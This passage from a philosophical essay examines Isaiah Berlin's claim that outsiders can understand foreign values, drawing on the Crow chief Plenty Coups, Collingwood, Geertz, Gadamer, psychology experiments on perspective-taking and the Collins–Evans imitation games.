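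Lear's reading of the four words is persuasive but uncertain. He sets aside the simpler idea that Plenty Coups was expressing dejection, because he thinks a reader who prefers it is relying on his own sense of what is true. That is a reason to be cautious about any reading, including Lear's, which would appeal to a philosopher interested in how concepts die. Linderman also records that Plenty Coups then said Linderman knew that part of his life as well as he did. Plenty Coups may simply have been telling Linderman that he didn't need to hear the rest.

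Another Crow, Joseph Medicine Crow, used the concept differently. He grew up on the reservation and wrote a memoir called *Counting Coup*. According to the Montana Office of Public Instruction's teaching guide to the book, when he returned from Germany after the Second World War he recited his war deeds to his relatives and counted the four coups that made him a chief. He had touched a living enemy, taken an enemy's weapon, led a war party and stolen horses from German SS officers. The guide also says that the time for counting coup "in the traditional sense" had passed, and Lear could reply that no German officer recognised a Crow boundary. But if Medicine Crow and his relatives thought he had counted coup, they had a better claim than Lear to say what counted as a coup. This leaves Lear's account of what the Crow lost in the 1880s largely intact, but it counts against his stronger claim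 that, once the world of intertribal war had gone, "nothing can count as counting coups".

### Collingwood, Geertz and Gadamer

Philosophers and anthropologists have disagreed about what an outsider like Lear is doing when he succeeds. R. G. Collingwood, an English philosopher and archaeologist of Roman Britain, thought that the outsider rethinks other people's thoughts. In *The Idea of History* (1946) he distinguished the outside of an event from its inside. When Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the outside was men moving across a river, and the inside was Caesar's defiance of the law of the Republic. A historian who reads an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of late Roman laws, has to see the situation as the emperor saw it, consider the possible ways of dealing with it and the reasons for each, and so arrive at the emperor's decision. Collingwood called this re-enactment. He held that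 the historian then has the same thought as the emperor, just as two people who follow a proof in Euclid do, and judges that thought while rethinking it.

Plenty Coups's diplomacy fits this account very well. He explained that the Crow had sided with the United States because they saw no other way to save their country, not because they loved the white man or hated the Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho. A reader can follow this reasoning and agree or disagree with it. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull disagreed, and thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to choose between the two men, while Taylor thinks Plenty Coups had the better grasp of reality.

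The coup-stick example fits Collingwood's account less well, because a Crow boy did not come to love honour by reasoning out the solution to a problem. Collingwood also excluded sensations and feelings from what a historian can re-enact. He wrote that we shall never know how the flowers smelt in the garden of Epicurus. If people care about an end largely because of how it feels to pursue it, a historian can re-enact the choices they made in pursuing it without learning much about why it appealed to them.

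In his 1985 reply to Zagorin, Berlin asked how anthropologists such as Bronisław Malinowski and Clifford Geertz find out how Trobriand Islanders or Balinese see the world, and he called this a genuine problem. Geertz, an American who had worked in Java, Bali and Morocco, had already published an answer in "From the Native's Point of View" (1974). He started from the scandal over the field diary that Malinowski's widow published in 1967. Malinowski had taught anthropologists to live among the people they study, and his admirers credited him with an extraordinary gift for sympathy, but in the diary he was often irritable with the islanders and wished he were somewhere else. His books about them were still good, so Geertz concluded that anthropologists don't need special sympathy and must come to understand people in some other way.

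Geertz thought anthropologists understand other people by reading public signs. He distinguished "experience-near" concepts, which people use effortlessly about themselves, such as "love", from "experience-distant" ones, which specialists use, such as the psychoanalyst's "object cathexis". An anthropologist tries to grasp the first kind well enough to connect it with the second. In Java, Geertz knew a young man whose wife had died suddenly. The man greeted everyone with a fixed smile and formal apologies for her absence, and used mystical techniques to flatten his emotions. Geertz didn't claim to have felt what the man felt. He made sense of the behavior by relating it to Javanese ideas, manners and religious practices. The Javanese distinguished a person's inner and outer sides, and held that a refined person should keep both calm. Geertz moved back and forth between such details and the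 whole, as someone learning baseball has to understand both what a hit is and what the game is about. He wrote that understanding other people is more like grasping a proverb or getting a joke than "achieving communion" with them.

Geertz's account works well for much of the Crow case. The stick, the names, the dances and the prayers were all public, and Lowie could record how they fitted together without wanting a scalp. The account also removes the most implausible requirement from Berlin's talk of getting into another person's skin. Its weakness for Berlin's purposes is that a skilled reader of signs could explain perfectly which acts brought honour among the Crow and still find it baffling that anyone would die for it. Geertz might answer that the bafflement would fade once the reader understood enough of the connections, just as someone may come to find a joke funny after having it explained.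 That often happens, but some people can explain a joke perfectly and never see why it is funny. A later section discusses whether a machine could read signs in Geertz's sense.

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that interpreters do not leave their own standpoint behind. He held that all understanding begins from the expectations people inherit from their own time, which he provocatively called prejudices. A reader without expectations would have no questions to ask of a text. Gadamer also used "horizon" to mean everything a person can see from where he stands. His horizon is therefore closer to Herder's than to Berlin's, and it moves as the person moves. When people understand something from the past, their horizon widens to take it in, which Gadamer called a fusion of horizons.

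Gadamer's second objection was about respect. A doctor may talk to a patient, or an examiner to a student, only to find out what the other person thinks, without considering whether that person is right. Gadamer thought that historians who merely reconstruct a past outlook treat the dead the same way, because they no longer allow that the dead might have something true to tell them. This is close to the demanding reading of Berlin, on which understanding a value includes feeling that it has some claim on us.

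Lear's book is good evidence for Gadamer's first objection. Sherman (2009) observes in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture* that Lear tells the story in the first person of the Crow, with himself as their "analyst", but takes his leading questions from ancient Greek ethics. When Lear asks how Plenty Coups could be courageous without a battlefield, he uses Aristotle's idea of courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness. Someone who had never read Aristotle might have asked instead about the dream, or about the dead. But Lear's Greek questions also helped him notice something that a reader without them could have missed, so his standpoint was useful as well as limiting.

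Berlin's test survives Gadamer's first objection because it concerns what someone can see while remaining an outsider. The objection does mean that every verdict comes from a particular place and time, so a value that one generation of readers finds unintelligible may make sense to the next. Berlin was closer to Gadamer here than his talk of "entering" other ways of life suggests. Horcher (2026), in *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history*, treats Gadamer as one of the thinkers who can help reconstruct the background of Berlin's idea of judgement, which Horcher considers strongly aesthetic. He also compares the practical wisdom of someone who has to act with that of a historian who looks on. Plenty Coups had to choose without knowing what the government would do next, while Lear knew what had happened. An interpreter who wants to see the choice as Plenty Coups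 saw it has to set that knowledge aside, which is difficult.

Collingwood therefore best explains how outsiders follow other people's choices, and Geertz best explains how they learn other people's concepts. Gadamer comes closest to explaining how anyone could see a foreign end as worth devoting a life to, because he thinks readers must be open to the possibility that the end should matter in their own lives. None of the three measured how often interpreters understand others correctly.

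### Imagining compared with asking

Psychologists can measure how well people understand someone else's perspective if that person is alive to confirm it. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), reported 25 experiments on whether telling people to adopt someone else's perspective makes them more accurate about that person. They first described some of the tests to 336 people online and asked them to predict the result. About 68 per cent expected people who took the other person's perspective to do better, and 16 per cent expected them to do worse.

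In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion in a photograph of a face, a posture or a pair of eyes, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or guessed whether people on video were lying. The researchers asked one group to imagine being the person in the picture and gave a control group no special instructions. The first group reported trying harder to take the other person's perspective, but was slightly less accurate, by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread). In the next nine experiments, participants predicted which activities, films, jokes, paintings or opinions a stranger or a partner would like. Imagining the other person's perspective made these predictions slightly worse on one of three measures of accuracy and made no reliable difference on the other two. Over all 25 experiments, it reduced accuracy by 0.23 standard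 deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.32. That effect is small, but most people expected imagining to improve accuracy.

Imagining another person's point of view made people rely less on their own, most clearly in a puzzle where they had to ignore something they knew but the person in the story did not. But what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Partners tend to have similar opinions, so a husband who assumes his wife agrees with him may do better than one who tries to imagine her point of view.

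The last experiment compared imagining with asking. Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion. Some predictors could use any strategy. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest first spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, without using the scale.

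| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined and wrote about the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half of the statements (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all of the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

The gap between the top two rows is too small to be reliable, but on another measure, the average distance between prediction and answer, those who imagined did significantly worse than the control group. Those who had asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. Confidence, rated from 0 to 10, did not differ reliably between groups, even between people who had just heard the answers and people who had imagined them, and it was hardly related to accuracy.

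People in the control groups were also trying to work out what somebody else thought, which already takes some imagination. The experiments therefore measured only the effect of a deliberate extra effort, and don't show that imagination is useless. As Eyal and colleagues point out, they also can't rule out situations in which the extra effort would help. Most participants were judging people from their own society, where one's own opinions are a fairly good guide. A modern reader who relied on his own opinions would badly misunderstand Plenty Coups, so the habit of doubting them should help more there. But doubt wouldn't tell him what to believe instead. No reader could have learned about the coup-stick by imagining harder, and Lear knew about it because Linderman had asked.

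An experiment by Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), described by Eyal and colleagues, points the same way. Participants guessed how somebody felt about a series of emotive pictures. Those who saw the pictures themselves were far more accurate than those who watched a video of the person's face, though participants greatly overrated how well they could read faces. This supports the advice to reconstruct a people's situation before trying to read their feelings. But imagining oneself in a situation can also mislead. Sighted people who walk around a room in a blindfold learn little about lifelong blindness, because they experience a sudden loss that someone born blind never had. A modern reader who imagines living in a medieval monastery may make the same mistake by thinking of everything he would miss that the monks had never had. Berlin's version of the test avoids this if the reader applies it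 carefully, since he has to imagine a person raised in those circumstances.

Epley and Eyal reviewed the wider literature in *Through a Looking Glass, Darkly* (2019) and reached the same conclusion. They expected perspective-taking to increase accuracy only in very specific circumstances, recommended asking people directly as the most widely effective method, and thought that people can seldom tell when their method works. Hostility makes matters worse. Epley warns in *Be Mindwise* that imagining the other side's view in a conflict can drive the two sides further apart, and in one earlier experiment, negotiators who took their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish they would be. Berlin's test most often matters when people consider a culture they already dislike, and those who rely on imagination alone may then picture its members as worse than they are and believe they have understood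 them.

A vivid sense of having understood proves very little, so anyone applying Berlin's test has to rely mostly on what the people in question said and did. Vico's twenty years of research are a better model than the direct understanding Berlin describes. The experiments, however, measured only how well people know what others think and want. Berlin's test also requires seeing a foreign end as one that a person could live for. A wife may predict that her husband would like to spend a year in Paris without having any idea what he sees in it.

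### Passing as an insider

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, devised an experiment that comes closer to the whole activity. Collins had spent many years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by violent events such as black hole collisions. As Physics World's *spot the physicist* recounts, he came to believe that he knew their language well enough to pass as one of them, although he could not do their research. Collins and Evans call this ability "interactional expertise", which means being fluent in a group's language without being able to do what its members do.

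To test it, they used an Imitation Game, the parlour game from which Alan Turing developed his test for machines. A judge who belongs to the group types questions to two hidden players, one who also belongs and one who is pretending, then says which is which and explains why. The researchers also record how many questions the judge needs and how sure he is, according to Times Higher Education's *Imitation of life*. Collins played the pretender himself, answering questions about gravitational waves, and *Nature* reported the outcome in 2006. Of nine physicists who compared his answers with a real specialist's, seven could not decide and two picked Collins as the specialist.

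The best-known games concern colour-blindness. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about red and green, so they have had every chance to learn to talk the same way. When they pretended to have normal colour vision, judges who did have it could not tell them from people with normal vision, according to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and their colleagues concluded that people well immersed in a group's language talk like its full members, and that others give themselves away. They suggested that anthropologists could use the game to check whether they had mastered the ways of the people they study.

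Collins (2004) argued in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but that a single person can learn it without having that kind of body. A community of colour-blind people, for example, would never have developed our colour words. If he is right, this helps Berlin, because someone who has never been poor, or never felt called by God, might learn to talk about it as the poor or the devout do by listening to them for long enough. The outsider needs a lot of conversation to do this, since Collins had years of it and colour-blind people have had a lifetime.

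Collins and Evans later moved from bodily differences to social ones. In *Quantifying the Tacit* (2014) they reported games with blind people and people with perfect pitch, and then with men and women, homosexuals and heterosexuals, and active Christians and secular students. They hoped the method would allow comparisons between countries and over time. They also asked whether members of a minority who have to live among a majority, such as black people in a mostly white society, pass as members of the majority more easily than the majority pass as members of the minority, as we would expect if people learn to pass through immersion.

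Other researchers have since adapted the method. One team used it to study blindness, collecting genuine and imitated reports from blind and sighted people and then showing transcripts to new judges. The judges were blind people, sighted specialists who train blind people to find their way about, and sighted people who rarely met a blind person. The team found evidence that immersion in a group can teach its tacit knowledge. Arminen, Segersven and Simonen (2019), in *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise*, applied the game to religion and distinguished active groups from latent ones. The distinction matters because a group whose members seldom meet has little shared talk for an outsider to learn or a judge to recognise.

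Judges can fail at the imitation game, as players can. In *The imitation game* (2017), Reisz, a journalist, describes visiting Cardiff and trying to tell a man from a woman pretending to be a man. Reisz confidently chose wrong. One journalist's mistake proves nothing about men and women. But an impostor may pass because the judge asked poor questions, so a single successful game is weak evidence of the impostor's understanding.

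These games match Berlin's test only in part. An outsider might pass as a devout Christian because he knows which hymns people sing at funerals, without seeing what anyone finds in the faith, or he might see why people devote their lives to God and fail because he doesn't know the hymns. The games also compare groups that live close together and usually share a language, whereas Berlin had in mind Homeric Greeks and medieval Japanese. But Collins and Evans added a judge from inside the group who can tell the outsider that he is wrong, which Berlin's account lacks. Anyone who applies Berlin's test to a living people can get this correction by asking them, as Lear's critics could ask the Crow. For a people that has died out, the nearest substitute is evidence that the interpreter did not use, such as a newly found letter or grave, which may fit or contradict his reconstruction.

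## If outsiders can understand a value, does that make it genuine?

What an outsider learns about a value by understanding it correctly depends on how he interprets Berlin's test. Berlin wrote about the test most plainly in letters to scholars who had questioned him. *More Explaining*, a selection of these letters edited by Henry Hardy and Mark Pottle, supports three readings. Understanding may be what makes something a human value. It may be evidence that the value meets needs all people share. Or it may only be a condition for discussing and judging the value fairly.

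### Definition, evidence or condition

In 1982 Berlin replied to an article about him by the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, who had taken him to mean that some things are values regardless of what human beings choose. Berlin denied this. He said an ultimate value is something that a person could choose as an end in itself, and that Berlin, imagining himself in that person's place, could conceive of people pursuing while remaining fully human. In January 1983 he told Parekh that something is a human value when other human beings can, at least in principle, understand the motives of those who pursue it. Both statements read as definitions of a value. Berlin thought that people need not choose a value deliberately, and that values mostly work through the delight, horror, hope or fear people feel when they picture some way of behaving, even in a dream.

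If a human value is defined as one that outsiders can understand, it is human in roughly the way that a language is human if people can learn to speak it. People can still live badly by such a value, just as they can tell lies in a language. The definition is also circular. Berlin identifies human ends by asking what people could pursue and still be human, and he identifies human beings partly by asking whether he can understand them: "no intelligibility, no humanity". The circularity does little harm if people recognise one another as human without a rule, as they recognise faces, but then the definition only restates what they already recognise.

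Elsewhere, Berlin treats understanding as a sign of something deeper in human nature. He told Parekh that "the nature of a human being, however various, limits possible ends". In a 1988 letter to the philosopher Henry Richardson, he argued that John Stuart Mill defended liberty because the bullying of public opinion attacks basic human needs, whether or not meeting those needs makes people happier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the same thought to Berlin's own defence of liberty: people need the freedom to think, imagine and choose, and anyone who takes it from them denies their nature. On this reading, an outsider who sees why a monk prizes silence has some reason to think that silence meets a need the outsider has too.

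An outsider's ability to understand a value does not by itself show that the value is genuine. Everyone understands envy, for example, though nobody needs it. People who understand each other must share some psychology, but they share weaknesses as much as needs. To move from understanding why someone wants something to concluding that it answers to a human need, the outsider must already know which wants are needs, and Berlin never gave an account of that.

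Berlin stated the third reading most clearly after Parekh objected that he would have to respect a society that kills people to reduce the sins they might otherwise commit. Berlin answered that he must make sure he understands such a society before judging it, and that he may then condemn it as strongly as he likes. He asked only that he be able to see the killers' point if he accepted their religious premises. He held this position for the rest of his life. In 1991 he wrote to Hardy, his editor, that there are beliefs one understands, totally condemns and would ideally like to eliminate. On this reading, outsiders must understand a value before judging it, but understanding it doesn't settle whether they should accept or condemn it.

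The definition and the condition fit together well, because understanding could determine which values are human and a separate judgement could determine which of them are good. This is probably the most accurate account of what Berlin believed, since he told Parekh that he was not "an objective realist about values" and had no idea what it would feel like to be one. But on this account "genuine" means no more than "human", so the test does not separate good values from bad ones. The evidence reading is more ambitious, and according to the encyclopedia, linking values to human nature gives a firmer basis for the few moral rules Berlin wanted to apply to everyone, but this reading also needs the most support from outside the test.

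### Evil that outsiders can understand

The main objection to treating the test as a test of worth is that people understand cruelty, domination and fanaticism quite well. *Othello* would make no sense to an audience that couldn't follow Iago. Some of Berlin's interpreters have overlooked this. William Galston and Jonathan Riley both look to him for universal limits on pluralism. *From Pluralism to Liberalism* (2010), an article on how political theorists have read Berlin, objects that the human horizon Galston and Riley rely on seems to include values and practices that they would want to call immoral.

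Berlin's examples support this. To show Parekh a conflict of values that no social reform could remove, he chose the one between love and the desire for power in Wagner's *Ring*. So he counts the desire for power as a value, and a man who wants to rule for the sake of ruling may have all his facts right. Elsewhere in the letter, Berlin says that society may frustrate a man's happiness if that happiness consists solely in gloating over the torments of others. He condemns such a man without denying that he is happy.

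He imagined creatures whose only aim was to destroy everything blue, with no myth, code or faith to justify it and no expectation of pleasure from it. He wrote that such creatures would not be human for him. But he could understand them again if their god hated blue, or if they simply enjoyed smashing blue things. Similarly, someone who hurts people for no reason is as baffling as the destroyers of blue, whereas someone who enjoys hurting people is a familiar kind of villain. The human horizon therefore excludes pointless aims much more reliably than vicious ones.

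Berlin returned to Nazism more often than to any other case. The Nazis and their helpers had murdered his grandfathers and other relatives in Riga in 1941, but he still refused to call the Nazis mad. He took this position with Parekh in 1982, with Hardy in 1991, and in his published conversations with the Iranian philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo. In his view, the Nazis wanted to protect their people from a deadly enemy, an end almost anyone can understand, but they falsely believed that Jews were "sub-men" who were systematically poisoning society. He thought the horrors may follow from this aim and belief together. In 1983 he suggested that slavery and untouchability, the Indian practice of treating some castes as polluting, might also rest on values like his own combined with false beliefs.

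This explanation lets Berlin say exactly what an outsider understands when he understands a Nazi, and it shows that the outsider need not find anything good in the murders. It also gives people something to argue about, because evidence can count against a belief about who poisoned the wells.

Berlin's explanation addresses only the factual part of the term "sub-man." A biologist can refute a theory about blood or descent, but someone who calls people sub-men is also claiming that the rules against killing do not cover them. Even if the theory had been true and some group really was less intelligent than the rest, it would not follow that killing its members was permissible. The Nazis therefore needed a moral premise as well as a false factual one.

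The Nazis' false beliefs were not always innocent mistakes. In his speech to SS generals at Posen in October 1943, Heinrich Himmler complained that every German seemed to know one decent Jew who ought to be spared. He knew that his countrymen had evidence against the doctrine, and he praised his men for killing anyway. People who hold on to a belief despite such evidence usually want something from it. Berlin came closer to this explanation when he described Nazism to Richardson as a violently distorted form of aggressive nationalism and biological mysticism, milder forms of which were common enough. On this account, the Nazis are intelligible because they shared passions with many other people, and correcting their false beliefs about biology would not have removed those passions.

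Berlin was not wholly consistent about this. A few pages after calling the Nazis' choices perfectly intelligible, he told Parekh that he literally could not empathise with Hitler's outlook if it offended against the basic code that people must share to form a society at all. In the 1983 letter he seems to be trying to resolve the inconsistency. He proposes that people who commit terrible acts merely because of false beliefs are still human beings with recognisable motives. When the acts don't follow merely from false beliefs, he is inclined to call them unintelligible, and in extreme cases mad or not human, and to protect himself against the people who commit them as he would against dangerous animals.

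Most people blame a murderer more if he knew the truth about his victim, but Berlin's rule risks putting such a murderer beyond blame, like a wolf. That is hard to reconcile with Berlin's claim in the same letter that a person who chooses evil behaves as a moral agent. He would have done better to admit that some people know exactly what they are doing, can be understood by others, and are wicked.

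### Asking the outsider to see something worth having

One possible repair is to require the demanding sense of "understanding", in which the outsider sees the value as worth pursuing as well as seeing why somebody pursues it. Berlin's wording leaves room for this, but he also accepts the easier sense. He told Parekh in 1982 that he must be able to conceive of himself as attracted to a value "or at least" to understand how someone might be. The 1983 letter is stricter. It requires that the outsider be able to conceive of himself pursuing the end in similar circumstances while remaining the kind of person he is, with roughly the outlook he has. A Quaker trying to understand a warrior would have to keep much of his Quakerism. This version excludes far more than the one in "The Pursuit of the Ideal".

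Philosophers of fiction have studied something similar, called imaginative resistance. David Hume described it in 1757 in "Of the Standard of Taste". He thought readers can easily enter into the mistaken science and theology of an old book, but that it takes "a very violent effort" to change their judgement of manners, meaning moral conduct. Kendall Walton, an American philosopher who studies make-believe, gave the best-known example in 1994. In his example, a story states that a woman named Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl. Readers who would accept ghosts or talking animals do not accept this. They conclude that the narrator is a bigot, or that they have misunderstood the story. Tamar Gendler's "The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance" (2000) made the question a subject in its own right.

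Readers' resistance shows that following someone's motives differs from accepting his values. Jonathan Littell's novel *The Kindly Ones* (2006) is narrated by a fictional SS officer, and readers can follow him for hundreds of pages. They would balk only if they had to accept, as a fact of the novel's world, that the massacres were right. So a value would pass the repaired test if an outsider could take up the evaluation itself, not only the psychology of the person who makes it.

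Whether that line is in the right place depends on why readers resist. Walton was drawn to the idea that they can't help it, because an author can decide what happened to Giselda's baby but not which kinds of facts make a killing right. Gendler thought that they mostly refuse, because they suspect the author of asking them to look at the real world in a way they reject. Hume seems to have held both views, since he wrote that he could not enter into vicious sentiments and that it would not be proper if he did. If Gendler is right, a reader's resistance shows what he is loyal to, and a reader who grew up among people who killed unwanted daughters might pass over Walton's sentence without noticing anything. Even if Walton is right, the resistance still depends on the reader's own beliefs about which facts matter.

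Hume's own examples show how much the result of such a test depends on the reader. He complained that some of the characters of the ancient poets, including Homer, lacked humanity and decency, and he thought that religious bigotry disfigured Corneille's *Polyeucte*, a play about a Christian martyr. A test that followed Hume's reactions would reject the values of Achilles and perhaps those of the martyrs, which Berlin meant his test to accept.

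"Worth pursuing" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the outsider judges it right to pursue the value, all things considered. Understanding then becomes approval, which Berlin always refused to accept. Or it may mean that the outsider can find something good in the value, even if other things outweigh it. This version is more promising, and it fits what Berlin wrote to Hardy in April 1991 about a way of life he wanted to see defeated. He hated terrorists of every kind, he wrote, but if they risked their lives he owed them a certain "extremely reluctant respect", because he valued integrity however misconceived.

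The weaker version has mixed results. It rules out cruelty for its own sake fairly well, because an outsider can see that a torturer enjoys himself without seeing anything good in the victim's pain. It deals less well with domination, because many readers of Homer do feel the splendour of a victor whom everyone fears. It does little to rule out fanaticism, because other people often share a fanatic's goal. The society that kills people to reduce their sins wants to save souls, as many gentle believers do. Fanatics go wrong mainly in what they are willing to do to others for that goal, which examining the goal itself will not reveal.

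### What Berlin's defenders add

Two of Berlin's interpreters, one of them Jason Ferrell, have argued that critics underrate the moral content of his view. Answering the charge of relativism, Ferrell distinguishes two positions that Berlin rejected. Relativism about knowledge contradicts itself, because anyone who declares that no claim is true for everybody is making a claim for everybody. Cultural relativism implies that people from different cultures cannot understand one another. Ferrell answers both with the human horizon, which he reads as including shared moral values as well as making mutual understanding possible. People achieve that understanding through what Berlin called the "sense of reality", a practical judgement about what is plausible in human affairs. A reader uses it to recognise, for example, that *Hamlet* did not come from the court of Genghis Khan.

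If Ferrell is right, an outsider who succeeds in understanding another people has also found shared moral ground from which to criticise them. Berlin's 1982 letter supports him. Berlin says there that anyone may condemn Nazi, Soviet or Aztec culture by appealing to values common to all human beings, and that people who denied those values could not communicate at all. Ferrell accepts that not everything within the horizon is admirable by liberal standards, and *From Pluralism to Liberalism* cites him as one of the few who see that the horizon includes more than liberal values.

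But common values may not be enough, because people can share them and disagree about whom they protect. German soldiers in 1941 believed in loyalty, honesty, courage and the care of children, and could easily discuss these values with a Frenchman or a Pole. But many of them did not believe that these values governed their treatment of Jews. Berlin's 1983 appeal to his Oxford colleague Herbert Hart has the same gap. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that, since people are vulnerable, roughly equal in strength and only moderately generous, any lasting society needs rules that limit violence, theft and deceit. He called these rules the minimum content of natural law. He also noted that a society can survive while it withholds their protection from a subject group, as slave-owning societies did. So Hart's minimum explains why every society has some rules against killing, but not why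 those rules should cover everyone.

Alex Zakaras defends Berlin in another way. He reads Berlin's pluralism as above all an ethical stance, which holds that empathy, imagination and freedom belong in any good human life. On this reading, Berlin prefers people who look beyond their own cultures and see their choices against a wide range of other valuable lives that no common scale can rank. He hopes such people will make politics more tolerant and humane. The test then matters for its effect on the person who applies it, even when it shows nothing about the value.

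This interpretation explains some passages that the others leave aside. Berlin told Parekh that he understood more about society and himself when he understood what attracts people to outlooks he rejected. In July 1991 he asked Hardy to imagine an eighteenth-century missionary who thinks a Native American's beliefs are rubbish but is moved by the man's spiritual attitude, and learns from it something about reality that Christianity had perhaps not shown him. Berlin would not have used that example if he had only wanted to sort values into human and inhuman.

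Zakaras's reading fits less well with Berlin's tolerance for people who never look beyond their own way of life. In November 1991 Berlin remarked that it could make no difference to a Bashkir on the far side of the Urals whether his culture differed from that of the Tadzhiks. Berlin wanted a variety of cultures to survive, and some survive because their members are not curious about the others. If imagination is part of any good life, those members live worse lives than they think, and an outsider who says so is ranking ways of life by his own favourite value. Empathy can also serve bad purposes. A confidence trickster needs to know what his victim longs for, and a torturer is more effective if he can imagine what his prisoner fears. So an ethic of empathy must also include some concern for the person understood, which understanding does not itself provide.

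### What a minimum morality has to supply

Berlin knew he needed something besides the test. In his 1959 Vienna lecture "European Unity and its Vicissitudes" he argued that the crimes of the previous decades had made Europeans aware of common moral rules they had taken for granted. In May 1991 he described these rules to Claude Galipeau, who was studying his political thought, as beliefs that many people have shared for long periods and in many parts of the world. He thought such agreement was as near to natural law as an empiricist like himself could come, and that anyone was entitled to enforce the rules, even against religious practices. He believed the British had been right to suppress suttee, the burning of Hindu widows on their husbands' pyres, and mentioned alongside it the crusaders who burned Jews alive along the Rhine. He admitted to Hardy that he knew the common rules mainly from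 the Western world and did not know much about Africa or the East.

Political theorists have tried to define the minimum more precisely. *From Pluralism to Liberalism* reports that Amy Gutmann's version includes avoiding extreme suffering, which Berlin had called the first public obligation. Riley lists rights to subsistence, to freedom from attack, arbitrary arrest and enslavement, to emigrate, and to some freedom of thought and expression, but concedes that Berlin never specified such a set. The article questions whether Berlin wanted a fixed standard. It interprets him as saying that people can judge responsibly without absolute principles and without merely repeating local custom. When Steven Lukes asked him how one decides what the bases for human rights are, Berlin replied, "How do you decide anything?" That is a fair reply to someone who demands a formula, but it gives little help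 to someone who has to explain to a widow's relatives why they must not burn her.

The weak point in Berlin's account is its appeal to what many people have believed. For most of recorded history, a great many people in many places accepted slavery, and a survey of moral opinion in the ancient Mediterranean would have shown that it was considered ordinary. Berlin could answer, as he did in 1983, that slavery rested on false beliefs about the enslaved. That is often true, and it is a better argument than the survey, but it means that the rule's authority never came from the number of people who believed in it.

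The test can help here if the outsider also applies it to the victims. Berlin usually asked whether he could understand the Nazi. But the doctrine of sub-men was about Jews, and anyone who tried to understand a Jewish tailor in Riga, what he hoped for his children and why he kept the Sabbath, would have found ends that a German tailor could recognise, and so learned that the doctrine was false. A reader could learn the same about slaves from a slave's memoir, and slaveholders in the American South had practical reasons for making it a crime to teach slaves to write.

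Even then he has learned a fact about the victims, but not yet a reason to protect them. Himmler's audience, for example, knew some decent Jews. A minimum morality has to add that people whose ends we can recognise have a claim on us, so we may not kill, enslave or torture them for our own ends, however intelligible ours are. It must also cover people whose ends nobody can recognise, such as a newborn child or a man too ill to explain himself. If a rule protected only those whom others understood, their safety would depend on other people's imaginations.

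## If outsiders cannot understand a value, is it outside the human horizon?

Berlin's best-known example of something beyond the human horizon, from his late autobiographical essay, is a people who worship trees only because the trees are made of wood. When he asks why they worship wood, they answer "Because it is wood" and can say no more. He could have understood them if they had thought the trees were symbols of fertility, or divine, or part of a grove sacred to Athena. As it is, he does not know what they mean, and he concludes, "They are not human for me." He adds that he can't even call their values subjective, because he can't conceive what it would be like to live that way.

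A reader who does not see why a Crow warrior planted his coup-stick can learn about the enemy, the names and the dances, and each fact will make the act less strange. Berlin blames the tree worshippers' practice rather than himself because the worshippers, as he describes them, have nothing to add to "it is wood". They have not made a factual mistake that someone could correct either, because trees really are wood. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had made a similar point in *Intention* (1957). If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, we ask what is good about having one, and he may say that he likes the smell of rivers. If he insists that nothing is good about it and he simply wants it, we no longer know what he means by "want". In the same way, "it is wood" describes a tree without saying what anyone could find holy, beautiful or useful in it.

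Berlin can be sure that his worshippers have nothing to add only because he invented them. A real traveller who heard the same answer through an interpreter on his first afternoon would have to decide whether it was the whole answer. Many English people touch wood after mentioning their good luck, and if a foreigner asked why it had to be wood, they would usually say that it just does. The custom still has a point, since they hope to avoid bad luck, but not everyone who follows a custom can explain it.

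### How observers go wrong

The obvious objection to Berlin is that the fault may lie in the observer, who may be ignorant, lazy, disgusted or self-interested.

Ignorance is the easiest of these to cure. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s and described them in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). When an old granary collapsed on people sitting in its shade, the Azande said that witchcraft had killed them. They knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they also wanted to know why the granary fell at the moment when those particular people were under it, and they explained this by witchcraft. A visitor who asked no further questions might have assumed that the Azande knew nothing about termites, and would have left thinking them absurd.

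Disgust is harder to overcome, because it makes people unwilling to ask about the practice that disgusts them. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said no sum would be enough. He then asked some Indians called Callatiae, who ate their dead parents, what payment they would take to burn theirs as the Greeks did. They cried out in horror and begged him not to speak of it. Both groups wanted to honour their parents, but neither would consider the other's way of doing it.

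A self-interested observer may gain by not understanding a value. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed to have identified a disease, "drapetomania", that made slaves run away. Anyone there could have understood why a slave ran away. But admitting that the runaways wanted the same freedom he wanted for himself would have forced Cartwright to give up his defence of slavery, so he called their wish for liberty a form of madness.

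Berlin also used the word "mad" for people he could not understand. In his 1983 letter to Bhikhu Parekh, he wrote of a berserk murderer who kills everyone in sight that "unless I myself am deranged" he had to think the murderer deranged. He saw that the fault might be his own, but the only cause he mentioned in that passage was the least likely one, his own derangement. But elsewhere, in a remark quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that if his work had any single tendency, it was a distrust of all claims to "incorrigible knowledge" about human behaviour. By that standard he could not be certain that a way of life is unintelligible, since that is also a claim about human behaviour.

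### Could any value fail the test?

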